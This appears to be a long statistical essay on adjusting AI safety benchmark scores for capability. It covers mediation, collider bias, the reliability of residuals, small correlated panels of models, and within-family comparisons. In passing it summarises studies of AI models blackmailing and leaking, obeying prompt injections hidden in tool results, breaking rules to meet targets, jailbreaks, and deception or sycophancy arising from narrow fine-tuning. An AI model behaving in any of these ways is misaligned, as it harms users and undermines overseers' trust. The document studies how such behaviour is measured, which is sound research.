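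Wang and colleagues then adjusted the safety ranks for capability and compared seven developers with at least three models each. Differences between developers accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining variation on the blackmail and leaking test and 57% on the jailbreak test, as we would expect if developers' choices mattered a lot. But they stress that none of this is causal. Each developer contributed only a few models, some developers' models covered a narrow range of capability, and the two knowledge tests may have missed differences in how well models act as agents.

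Both explanations often apply to the same result. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer, especially among proprietary models. It attributes this to what is probably a combination of instruction following, reasoning and safety tuning. Instruction following and reasoning could be mediators, while safety tuning is separate work that the same developers may have done. The benchmark's results don't show how much each contributed.

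### Hidden differences between equally capable models

Even if a researcher only wants the direct effect, controlling for capability as a mediator can introduce bias when some hidden factor affects both capability and safety.

Suppose a training method works as in the original example, adding 10 points of capability, 0.6 points of safety for each of these, and 2 points of safety directly. Some developers also have better training data, which adds 10 points of capability and, apart from the effect of that capability, another 5 points of safety. The method and the data are unrelated, so there is one model for each combination:

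| Uses the method | Has better data | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50 | 50 |
| No | Yes | 60 | 61 |
| Yes | No | 60 | 58 |
| Yes | Yes | 70 | 69 |

The raw comparison gives the right total effect. Models with the method average 63.5 on safety and models without it average 55.5, a difference of 8. But comparing only the two models with a capability of 60 makes the method appear to lower safety by 3 points, when its direct effect is +2. A regression on all four models gives the same −3, and a capability slope of 1.1 instead of 0.6. Without the method, a model could reach a capability of 60 only by having better data, so the adjusted comparison is between a model with the method and a model with better data.

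Cinelli and colleagues illustrate this kind of bias with the birth-weight paradox. Babies of mothers who smoke have a higher risk of dying than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, they have a lower risk. Smoking probably doesn't protect small babies. If a small baby's mother didn't smoke, something else must have caused the low weight, such as a birth defect or malnutrition, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking. Birth weight is a collider, a common effect of two causes. Comparing cases with the same value of a collider makes unrelated causes look related.

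Researchers could remove the bias in the example by including data quality in the regression. But developers disclose little about their training data, and an outsider may not know which hidden factors to look for.

### What remains after the adjustment

Psychologists have a related worry about residuals, which applies even to someone with no interest in causes. Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, argue that removing what one variable shares with another (partialling) can leave a variable with an unclear meaning. If a score has a correlation of *r* with the variable that the researcher removes, then

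correlation between raw and adjusted scores = √(1 − *r*²).

The adjusted score is also less reliable, because the adjustment removes real differences between models and leaves the random error in place. If the raw score has a reliability of *R*, the adjusted score has a reliability of about (*R* − *r*²) ÷ (1 − *r*²). These are the results for four benchmarks from the 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, assuming a raw reliability of 0.90 and treating their rank correlations as ordinary ones:

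| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation between raw and adjusted scores | Reliability of adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| QuALITY | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Adjusting for capability therefore changes scores most on the benchmarks that seem to need it most. Nearly half of the variation in adjusted QuALITY scores would be noise.

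Lynam and colleagues used data from 696 prison inmates to test how much partialling matters in practice. One example was aggression, which can be reactive (a response to a threat or provocation) or proactive (unprovoked and meant to achieve something). Scales for the two often correlate at 0.60 to 0.80, so researchers statistically remove one from the other to study what is distinctive about each. Across three such pairs of scales, the residualized scores bore little resemblance to the raw scores, either in how their items related to one another or in how the scores related to other scales. A finding about the residual may therefore not apply to the trait the original scale measured.

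The problem is worse for scales that measure several things at once, because the adjustment may remove one and leave another. Adjusting TruthfulQA scores for capability, for example, probably removes much of the effect of factual knowledge, but the remainder could reflect honesty, familiarity with similar questions, or a quirk of the answer format. Lynam and colleagues advise researchers to decide whether their conclusions are about the original scale or the residualized one. Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues repeated the warning for clinical psychology in *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores* (2023), which calls partialing intuitively appealing but "fraught with undesirable consequences" when predictors are correlated.

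### The case for adjusting

Defenders of adjusted scores can accept the arithmetic in all of these examples, because they want to measure only the differential safety progress a technique brings. If capability is going to rise by 10 points over the next year anyway, the 6 points of safety that come with it will arrive regardless, and only the other 2 points depend on the new method. Cinelli and colleagues likewise consider it appropriate to control for a mediator when estimating the direct effect, as long as no hidden factor affects both the mediator and the outcome.

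The sign flip looks less absurd from this point of view. A method with a direct effect of −1 raises capability by 10 points and safety by 5, but an ordinary 10-point increase in capability would have raised safety by 6. A developer that can get the same capability some other way should do so. The adjusted score of −1 is the correct difference between the two options, and it misleads only if someone presents it as the change in the model's safety.

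The 6 points may also overstate how much capability improves safety overall, because a more capable model can be more useful for building weapons. Someone who counts the indirect gain on a truthfulness test should also count the indirect harm on tests of hazardous knowledge, and a single benchmark score doesn't include that harm.

Controlling for capability removes some differences in scores that never reflected safety. Lynam and colleagues describe a classic case from 1941, in which psychologists used tests of mechanical ability to predict how well people would fly planes. The tests predicted performance better once the analysis also included verbal ability, because candidates needed verbal skill to read the instructions. Capability can affect safety benchmarks in the same way. If a model scores higher on a bias test because it reads the passages more carefully, removing that part of the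 score doesn't necessarily erase any reduction in bias.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* also favors safety gains that come through capability. It says that "the ideal" is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. Ren and colleagues recommend judging new techniques partly by whether they make safety improve with scale, since researchers could then move on to other problems. The post *The Sweet Lesson* similarly argues that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute. One of its examples is deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules before they answer, so that more computation when answering can make them safer. The technique relies on better reasoning as the mediator.

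These defenses are convincing for researchers and funders who want to know where extra work would make a difference. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, provides the kind of finding they need: safety fine-tuning reduced vulnerability substantially more than capability growth alone would predict. But the defenses hold only if the capability would have come anyway, at about the same time. They are also of little use to a buyer, who gets all 8 points of safety wherever they came from.

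Ordinary residuals are also bad at detecting the techniques that Ren and colleagues consider ideal. Suppose that safety is 40 + 0.2*C* without a technique and 16 + 0.6*C* with it, where *C* is capability:

| Capability | Safety without the technique | Safety with the technique | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| 80 | 56 | 64 | 8 |
| 100 | 60 | 76 | 16 |

A test on models with a capability score of 60 would find no benefit. If every developer adopted the technique, a newly fitted line would have a slope of 0.6 and every residual would be zero, although the strongest model had gained 16 points. The change would appear in the slope, so researchers need to compare slopes for models with and without the technique. Ren and colleagues found that the slope of TruthfulQA accuracy against capability was 30.8 for base models and 38.2 for chat models, which is about a quarter steeper. This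 suggests that truthfulness rises somewhat faster with capability after chat training, but they calculated capability separately for the two groups, so the scales may not match.

### Separating direct and indirect effects

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers could report both effects, which causal mediation analysis is meant to estimate. The documentation for Stata, a statistics program, uses the example of exercise and endorphins. The indirect effect of exercise is how much the outcome would change if people's endorphins shifted from their level without exercise to their level with it, while their actual exercise stayed the same. For a safety technique, the indirect effect is the change in safety from giving a model the capability that the technique would produce, without otherwise using the technique.

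Nobody observes a model in that state, so the analysis has to rely on assumptions. The standard ones are that, after accounting for everything the researcher has measured:

1. Nothing else influences both the use of the technique and safety.
2. Nothing else influences both the use of the technique and capability.
3. Nothing else influences both capability and safety.
4. The technique doesn't change some third thing that influences both capability and safety.

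Experiments that apply the technique to one copy of a base model and not to another can largely ensure the first two. They don't guarantee the third, because the researcher doesn't control how much the technique changes capability. Testing the third would require varying capability separately, for instance by training models of several sizes on the same data with the same safety training. Even then, size might affect safety other than through capability.

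The fourth assumption fails easily. A technique that teaches a model to reason for longer may raise its scores on both capability and safety tests. Longer reasoning is then a common cause of both scores, and one that the technique created. Measuring the length of the reasoning wouldn't fix the standard analysis, because it would still be unclear whether the safety gain from longer reasoning counts as part of the direct or the indirect effect.

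The researcher also needs an accurate measure of capability and must allow for the technique changing the slope. In the example where the slope rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the direct effect is 0 points at a capability of 60 and 16 points at 100, so a single figure would be meaningless without the capability level. Few panels of public models could meet all these requirements. The total effect is much easier to estimate because it requires only the first assumption.

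### Matching the score to the question

| Question | Score to use |
|---|---|
| How safe is this model for the people who will use it? | Raw score |
| Did a training change make a model safer overall? | Raw score, with and without the change |
| Did the change add more safety than the same increase in capability normally brings? | Adjusted score, if no hidden factor affects both capability and safety |
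| Is this model safer than others that are equally capable? | Adjusted score, as a description and not as evidence of the cause |
| Did a developer do more effective safety work than its rivals? | Adjusted score, with the warning that the usual amount of work earns no credit |
| Did safety work across the whole industry make models safer? | Raw scores over time, with separate evidence on what caused the change |
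| Does a technique make safety improve as capability grows? | Raw scores at several capability levels, to compare slopes with and without the technique |

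## How far can a correlation from twenty models be trusted?

To adjust for capability, researchers must estimate a slope or correlation from a limited set of models. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, and several later studies used fewer than 20. A different set of models could have given a noticeably different estimate. The usual margin of error understates this uncertainty because many of the models are related.

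### The margin of error for 26 models

The standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation *r* from *n* independent models is to convert it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)),

which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3). This is called the Fisher transformation. For a correlation of 0.40 from 26 models, *z* is 0.424 and the standard error is 0.209. The 95% interval for *z* is 0.424 ± 1.96 × 0.209, or 0.015 to 0.832. Converting those limits back into correlations gives 0.01 to 0.68. (Rank correlations have slightly wider intervals.)

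A benchmark exactly at the 0.40 cut-off for a "low" correlation could therefore have almost no relationship with capability, or one as strong as the average correlation between two capability tests. These are the intervals for some of the benchmarks in the 2024 study:

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | 95% interval if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
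| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 | 0.09 to 0.72 |
| Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | −0.06 to 0.64 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | −0.12 to 0.61 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | −0.37 | −0.66 to 0.02 |

With 26 models, any measured correlation between 0.01 and 0.68 is compatible with a true value on either side of the 0.40 cut-off. TruthfulQA, ETHICS and six other benchmarks have correlations above that range, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the study's main finding. But 26 models are too few to confidently class Chatbot Arena and the two AdvGLUE tests as high, or Discrim-Eval and CrowS-Pairs as low. Distinguishing a measured correlation of 0.50 from 0.40 would take almost 250 independent models.

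### Why related models count for less

Fisher's formula assumes that each model is an independent draw. In the 2024 study, eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen1.5, five were Llama models, and all 26 came from about eight developers. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and sometimes a base model. Models from different developers may also have trained on the same web pages, or one may have trained on another's answers (distillation).

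*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of this in multiple-choice answers. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

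Research on panels of AI judges gives a sense of how much information such overlap can destroy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify the same sentences, and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that would be equally informative gives

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

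Shared errors don't by themselves reduce 26 models to two or three independent data points for a correlation. If every model makes the same mistake on an item, a majority vote on that item fails, but all the models' scores fall by the same amount, so the correlation between safety and capability doesn't change. Shared errors make a correlation less reliable when some models share more of them with each other than with the rest of the panel.

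This clustering is moderate in recent data. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 on average within model families and 0.26 between them. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, found 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

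For a correlation between capability and safety, what matters is whether related models are similar in both respects. Suppose a panel of *n* models consists of families with *m* models each. Let *ρ*_C be the correlation between the capabilities of two models in the same family, and *ρ*_S the correlation between their departures from the safety trend. The effective number of models is then roughly

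*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*_C × *ρ*_S).

With 24 models, three from each of eight developers, and both correlations at 0.6, the effective sample size is 24 ÷ 1.72, or about 14. The interval around a correlation of 0.40 widens to −0.17 to 0.77. If every developer instead contributed models from the whole range of capability, *ρ*_C would be close to zero and the effective sample size would stay close to 24.

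The formula assumes that safety changes with capability in the same way at every developer. If larger models are safer at some developers and less safe at others, the effective number is closer to the number of developers. Wang and colleagues found hints of this in their test of blackmail and leaking, where the correlation between capability and safety was +0.71 for five Anthropic models and −1.00 for four Mistral models. But four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect correlation in either direction would appear by chance one time in 12.

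### How the choice of models changes the correlation

Even a precise correlation describes only the kind of panel it came from, and it shrinks when the models are more alike in capability. If the trend and the scatter around it stay the same, and the new panel has *k* times the original spread in capability, a correlation of *r* becomes

*rk* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²).

TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 would fall to 0.57 in a panel with half the spread in capability and to 0.33 in a panel with a quarter of it. At 0.33, the benchmark would count as "low", even though the relationship between capability and truthfulness hadn't changed. A researcher can therefore make a benchmark look independent of capability by testing only frontier models, or make it look more dependent by adding a few very small ones.

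Safety training can have an even larger effect. Capability and safety have a correlation of 0.91 among the five imaginary models used earlier to illustrate residuals. Suppose a researcher adds two small models that score 40 and 50 on capability but, after heavy safety training, both score 90 on safety. The correlation falls to 0.09. Adding models with heavy safety training at the top of the capability range would instead strengthen the trend. For this reason, Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations again as developers adopt new methods such as refusal training.

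### An audit that kept growing

The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues is the most detailed example of how results can change with the panel of models. They wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. The audit covered four benchmarks and 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers. R-Judge has 571 records of agents' actions for a model to judge, and AgentHarm has 44 harmful tasks. InjecAgent (300 cases) and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the information its tools return. Only five models had AgentDojo results, too few for a useful correlation.

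Eighteen models had usable results on the other three benchmarks, which ranked them very differently. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 but the worst R-Judge specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels as harmless.

An early version of the panel seemed to show a general trade-off between those two scores. With seven models, their correlation was −0.64. With 18, it was +0.02. Several other correlations also moved toward zero as the panel grew, though one moved away from it:

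| Scores compared | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9) | +0.16 (20) |
| R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail and leaks, adjusted for capability | +0.41 (18) | +0.23 (25) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |

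The correlation of −0.64 across seven models was never strong evidence of a trade-off, because its Fisher interval runs from −0.94 to 0.22. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. We would expect about the same share from seven independent models if the two scores were unrelated.

The change in the MMLU correlation is harder to explain as ordinary sampling error. For nine independent models, the confidence interval around 0.85 is 0.43 to 0.97, which excludes the later value of 0.16. The first nine models were evidently not like a random sample of the later panel. Researchers also tend to notice the most striking early correlations, which are the most likely to shrink.

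To check the relationship between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks, Wang and colleagues added 19 newer models. The correlation was +0.54 among the first six and +0.01 among the other 13. The combined estimate of −0.16 includes the original models, so it isn't an independent replication. The interval for the change from the original panel, −0.25 to +0.78, includes zero, so the true relationship may not have changed. Sets of models with the original mix of developers had a median correlation of −0.17, so a different mix doesn't explain the weaker result.

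Some comparisons were much more stable. Across the 20 models with both results, capability correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The difference between these correlations was −1.00, with an interval of −1.48 to −0.49, and it stayed large whichever developer's models Wang and colleagues left out. Twenty models can be enough to show a difference that big. But the researchers didn't repeat the customer-service test on the newer models, so we don't know whether the difference would hold on the larger panel.

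### Adjusted results and what a null result means

Wang and colleagues adjusted for MMLU and GPQA scores, then compared the same three benchmarks with success at customer service, avoidance of blackmail and leaks, and performance on a jailbreak test based on 50 forbidden requests in three disguises.

Of the nine adjusted correlations, only the one between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, +0.72 across 19 models, was clearly different from zero. A Fisher interval that treats the models as independent runs from 0.38 to 0.89, but resampling whole developers gave a wider interval of 0.17 to 0.97. The true correlation is probably positive, but its size is very uncertain.

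The +0.72 correlation is also less surprising than it looks, because both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. It suggests that the tests share something beyond static knowledge, but it doesn't show that either measures safety in general. Two models with jailbreak scores had no usable AgentHarm result. The correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78 whatever scores Wang and colleagues assumed for them. However, if both models were very safe on AgentHarm, the interval from resampling developers would run from −0.22 to 0.90.

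None of the three benchmarks had a detectable relationship with customer-service success after the adjustment. It would be convenient to conclude that they measure safety and not the ability to complete tasks, but the panel was too small to show this. For 18 independent models, the smallest true correlation that a study would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, has a *z* of

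(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ √15 ≈ 0.72,

which corresponds to a correlation of 0.62. Wang and colleagues estimate that they had only about a 35% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40. The interval for AgentHarm and customer-service success runs from −0.79 to +0.23, so safer models on AgentHarm could be considerably worse at ordinary tasks than their knowledge scores suggest.

Evidence of independence requires a confidence interval that contains only negligible correlations. If correlations between −0.2 and 0.2 count as negligible, this takes about 97 independent models, even when the measured correlation is exactly zero.

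The same caution applies to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. It measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when there is no overall agreement and 1 when all the rankings are identical. *W* was 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), and the paper describes the rankings as essentially unrelated. But ten of the 12 models had an attack success rate of zero on one of the benchmarks, InjecAgent, so it couldn't rank those ten against each other. A low *W* can also mean that some rankings are opposed rather than unrelated. Models that did better on AgentDojo tended to do worse on a test of whether agents break rules to meet targets, although this result wasn't significant after correcting for testing six pairs of benchmarks.

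### More questions or more models?

Adding items to a benchmark reduces the sampling error in each model's score, but it doesn't reduce the error in a correlation that comes from testing a limited number of models.

Item noise was small in the audit by Wang and colleagues. In the five tests where they compared item noise with the differences between models, the largest standard error for any model was 13% to 25% of the standard deviation between models. At 25%, noise in one of the two scores being correlated would reduce a true correlation of 0.40 to about 0.39. The uncertainty from having only 26 models is far larger. Most of the tests also ranked models almost identically when the researchers resampled the items. The exception was the blackmail and leaking test, whose two scenarios agreed only moderately.

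A confidence interval that covers only item noise can therefore look very precise. Kohli's estimate of 2.18 effective votes has an interval of 2.07 to 2.31, which comes from resampling the 1,000 items while keeping the same nine judges, so, as Kohli points out, it doesn't apply to other panels. Resampling items also doesn't show how much scores would change if researchers ran the same model again, and Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark.

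### Resampling developers

The simplest way to allow for related models is to resample them in groups, which is called a cluster bootstrap:

1. Group the models by developer or family.
2. Draw as many groups as there were originally, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Recalculate the correlation using all the models in the drawn groups.
4. Repeat this many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

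For AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, there were only eight developers and therefore 6,435 possible draws, so Wang and colleagues could calculate all of them. But with so few groups the interval is unreliable, and they treat it as a description instead of a formal test. Desai and colleagues grouped their 53 models by family, which gave them 31 groups. Grouping by family gives more groups than grouping by developer, but it ignores anything that one developer's families have in common. Neither approach would detect a hidden relationship like the one that may exist between text-unicorn and Palmyra.

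Studies that compare pairs of models can overstate their certainty because each model appears in many pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used 703 pairs drawn from only 38 models, each appearing in 37 pairs. Tieman and Markou resampled the models because resampling the pairs would have made the results look much more certain than they were.

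A quicker check is to recalculate the correlation leaving out one developer at a time. For R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety, the correlation was +0.02 with every developer included and ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 with one left out. This range shows when a result depends on a single developer, but it isn't a confidence interval.

Researchers can also fix the panel before seeing any results, so that they can't stop adding models when the correlation looks interesting. Before testing their last batch of candidates, Wang and colleagues wrote down which 17 models they would try and the rules for excluding them. They also recorded a prediction that the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks would fall between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded the original −0.44. The correlation did fall in that range, but its interval included −0.44. Wang and colleagues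 call all their analyses exploratory because nobody independently timestamped these notes and each stage followed from earlier results.

### Methods from evolutionary biology

Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. Humans and mice, for example, are similar partly because they share ancestors. Phylogenetic regression uses a family tree to estimate how similar the residuals of any two species should be. A group of close relatives then gets less weight than the same number of distantly related species.

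Accounting for shared ancestry can greatly change a result. Whitney, Boussau and colleagues (2011), in *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited*, reanalyzed data on 29 species to test whether genome size is related to a measure that combines population size and mutation rate. Ordinary regression gave a slope of −1.17 (*p* < 0.001). Accounting for the species' family tree changed it to −0.33 (*p* = 0.137). Critics objected that the tree might be wrong, but Whitney and colleagues replied that ordinary regression also assumes a tree, one in which humans are no more closely related to mice than to bacteria.

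A similar analysis of language models would need a family tree of models. *PhyloLM* (2024) builds one from the text that models produce, treating the words a model chooses in a given context like variants of a gene. The resulting tree recovers known model families. Tieman and Markou measure similarity by how well two models' answers compress together, and their measure predicts which models share wrong answers on unrelated tests. Either method could reveal relationships that developers haven't disclosed.

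The results would depend on how researchers converted similarity into expected correlations between residuals. In the genome study, a more flexible evolutionary model restored the strong relationship under four of the six trees tested, although those versions fit the data less well. A tree also gives each model a single line of descent, whereas a language model may derive from one company's base model, another's distilled answers, and web data that everyone uses.

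## Is it better to compare versions of the same base model?

Comparing versions of the same base model is usually the better way to judge a safety technique. A researcher can train one copy of the model with the technique and another without it, then test both for safety and capability. The copies share an architecture, pretraining data and many choices that the developer never published, so none of these can explain a difference between them. However, the result may hold only for the model tested, and shared ancestry makes correlations across models less reliable.

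### What each method estimates

Let *S*₁ and *C*₁ be the safety and capability of the version with the technique, and *S*₀ and *C*₀ those of the version without it. The experiment gives two differences:

*D* = *S*₁ − *S*₀ and *G* = *C*₁ − *C*₀.

A residual, *S* − (*a* + *bC*), instead compares a single model with a line fitted to many. If a researcher scores both versions against the same fixed line, the difference between their residuals is

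(*S*₁ − *a* − *bC*₁) − (*S*₀ − *a* − *bC*₀) = *D* − *bG*.

Comparing two versions of the same base model cancels the intercept *a* and anything else that adds the same amount to both safety scores. The slope *b* matters only if the technique changes capability. If the safety score rises by *D* = 6 points and capability doesn't change (*G* = 0), the adjusted gain is 6 whatever the slope. If capability rises by *G* = 5, the adjusted gain is still 6 with a slope of zero, but 2.7 with a slope of 0.66.

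| | Within-model difference | Residual across models |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much did the technique change this model? | Is this model safer than others of similar capability? |
| Formula | *S*₁ − *S*₀ | *S* − (*a* + *bC*) |
| Models needed | Two versions of one base | A panel of models |
| The developer's other choices | Cancel if both versions share them | Stay in the residual |
| Main dependence | The base model and its size | The panel and the capability covariate |

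### Trends within and between families

The slope from a mixed panel can have the wrong sign for any particular family of models. Suppose three developers each release a small, a medium and a large model:

| Family | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40, 50, 60 | 54, 50, 46 |
| Q | 50, 60, 70 | 69, 65, 61 |
| R | 60, 70, 80 | 84, 80, 76 |

Across all nine models, capability and safety have a correlation of 0.50, and the fitted line rises by 0.55 safety points per capability point. But within every family, safety falls by 0.4 points per capability point. The overall trend is positive only because the developers with more capable models also have safer ones. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

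The reversal can change whether a technique appears to improve safety after adjusting for capability. If a technique adds 10 points of capability and 2 points of safety to Q's medium model, the adjusted gain is 2 − 5.5 = −3.5 with the overall slope, but 2 + 4 = +6 with the slope within families.

The usual remedy is to give each family its own intercept:

*S* = *a*_family + *bC* + residual.

This is equivalent to subtracting each family's averages from its models' scores before fitting the line. In the example, it gives the correct slope of −0.4 and intercepts of 70, 89 and 108. The 19-point gap between the intercepts for Q and R is the difference in safety between equally capable models from the two families. At a capability of 60, for example, the safety scores are 65 for Q and 84 for R.

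Family intercepts have drawbacks. A family with only one model contributes nothing to the slope. Noise in the capability measure also matters more, because comparing models within families discards the differences between families. In the example, only half of the variance in capability is within families, so a covariate with a reliability of 0.90 across the panel would have a reliability of about 0.80 within families.

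The formula also assumes that every family has the same slope, which is doubtful because Wang and colleagues found both positive and negative correlations within developers. One author of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* preferred correlations within a single class or family of models because different techniques may tie different safety properties to capability. Capturing such differences would take separate slopes as well as separate intercepts, and therefore several models per class. The author also didn't claim that a correlation would persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques.

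A real example of opposite trends comes from Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which users can switch between answering directly and "thinking" first. The weights stay the same, so this comparison is even tighter than one between two trained copies. These are the shares of harmful requests that received an unsafe final answer:

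| Parameters | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Larger models were mostly safer, but thinking made the final answers less safe at every size, although the difference for the largest model could be due to chance (*p* = 0.054). From the trend with size alone, one might have expected any gain in capability to improve safety. However, Latif and colleagues didn't measure how much thinking raised capability. They also ran the two larger models in a compressed form, which may have affected the trend with size.

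### Reasoning training at three sizes

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and fine-tuned the two smaller models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning, none of them harmful. They then tested whether the models complied with 300 harmful requests, and measured safety knowledge with SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, and capability with GPQA.

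They also trained versions with a possible remedy, which penalizes the model during training for moving along the direction in its internal activity that separates refusing from complying.

| Model | Version | Harmful compliance | SafetyBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Original | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% |
| | Reasoning training | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
| | Reasoning training with penalty | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% |
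| 7 billion | Original | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% |
| | Reasoning training | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% |
| | Reasoning training with penalty | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% |
| 14 billion | Original | 7.0% | 82.9% | 38.4% |
| | Reasoning training, run 1 | 6.3% | 82.7% | 46.7% |
| | Reasoning training, run 2 | 4.7% | 83.2% | 44.2% |

Among the original models, SafetyBench and GPQA scores rise together. Reasoning training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's GPQA score and lowered its SafetyBench score, as in the imaginary families. But the GPQA gain was 11 questions out of 448, which could easily be chance. Some of the SafetyBench drop may also come from the test's format, which cuts answers off after 16 tokens and counts a missing answer as wrong. This would penalize a model that had learned to reason before answering.

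The increase in harmful compliance is more convincing because the rate roughly doubled at both smaller sizes, and repeated grading of the same answers changed it by little more than a point.

The versions trained with and without the penalty had the same data and settings, so the difference between them is the penalty's effect. The penalty reduced harmful compliance by 10.3 points in the smaller model and 14.0 in the larger, while GPQA fell by 2.7 and 4.4 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the penalty mostly preserves reasoning, partly because they compare the results with the original models. Relative to the original 7-billion-parameter model, GPQA fell by only 2.0 points, and scores on one of two competition mathematics tests rose. This comparison is also legitimate, because it measures what a developer would gain or lose from the whole procedure.

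Neither run on the 14-billion-parameter model made it less safe. The model's size may not be the reason, because these runs also used different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, and one used more than twice as many examples. The problem also didn't appear in every small model. The same kind of training reduced harmful compliance from 12.7% to 5.0% in Google's Gemma 3 4B. In Mistral's Ministral 3 3B, harmful compliance fell slightly, from 34.0% to 30.7%, but GPQA fell from 41.5% to 19.0%, so reporting only the safety change would have hidden serious damage.

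### Flagging a loss of capability

Researchers can also use a change in capability as a warning instead of subtracting its effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) does this in EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts.

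They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and compared every result with the model it started from. The benchmark has 3,202 items covering eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and abusive content, and leaves out items on the same subject as the training data. If *r*₀ is the rate of a bad behavior before fine-tuning and *r*₁ the rate afterwards, the score is

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ (1 − *r*₀),

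or the share of the possible increase that actually happened. A rise from 0.60 to 0.77 scores 0.425, while the same rise from zero scores 0.17. This matters most for deception, where the original models already had rates of 0.46 to 0.70.

For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same prompts with good answers. These copies showed almost no increase in bad behavior, so the bad answers caused the increase rather than fine-tuning itself. Comparing a trained model only with its untouched base can't separate these two causes.

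They measured capability with tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. If bad behavior rises and average capability falls by more than 5 percentage points, they flag the result as potentially confounded. These are the averages over the 13 datasets:

| Model | Increase in bad behavior | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
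| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

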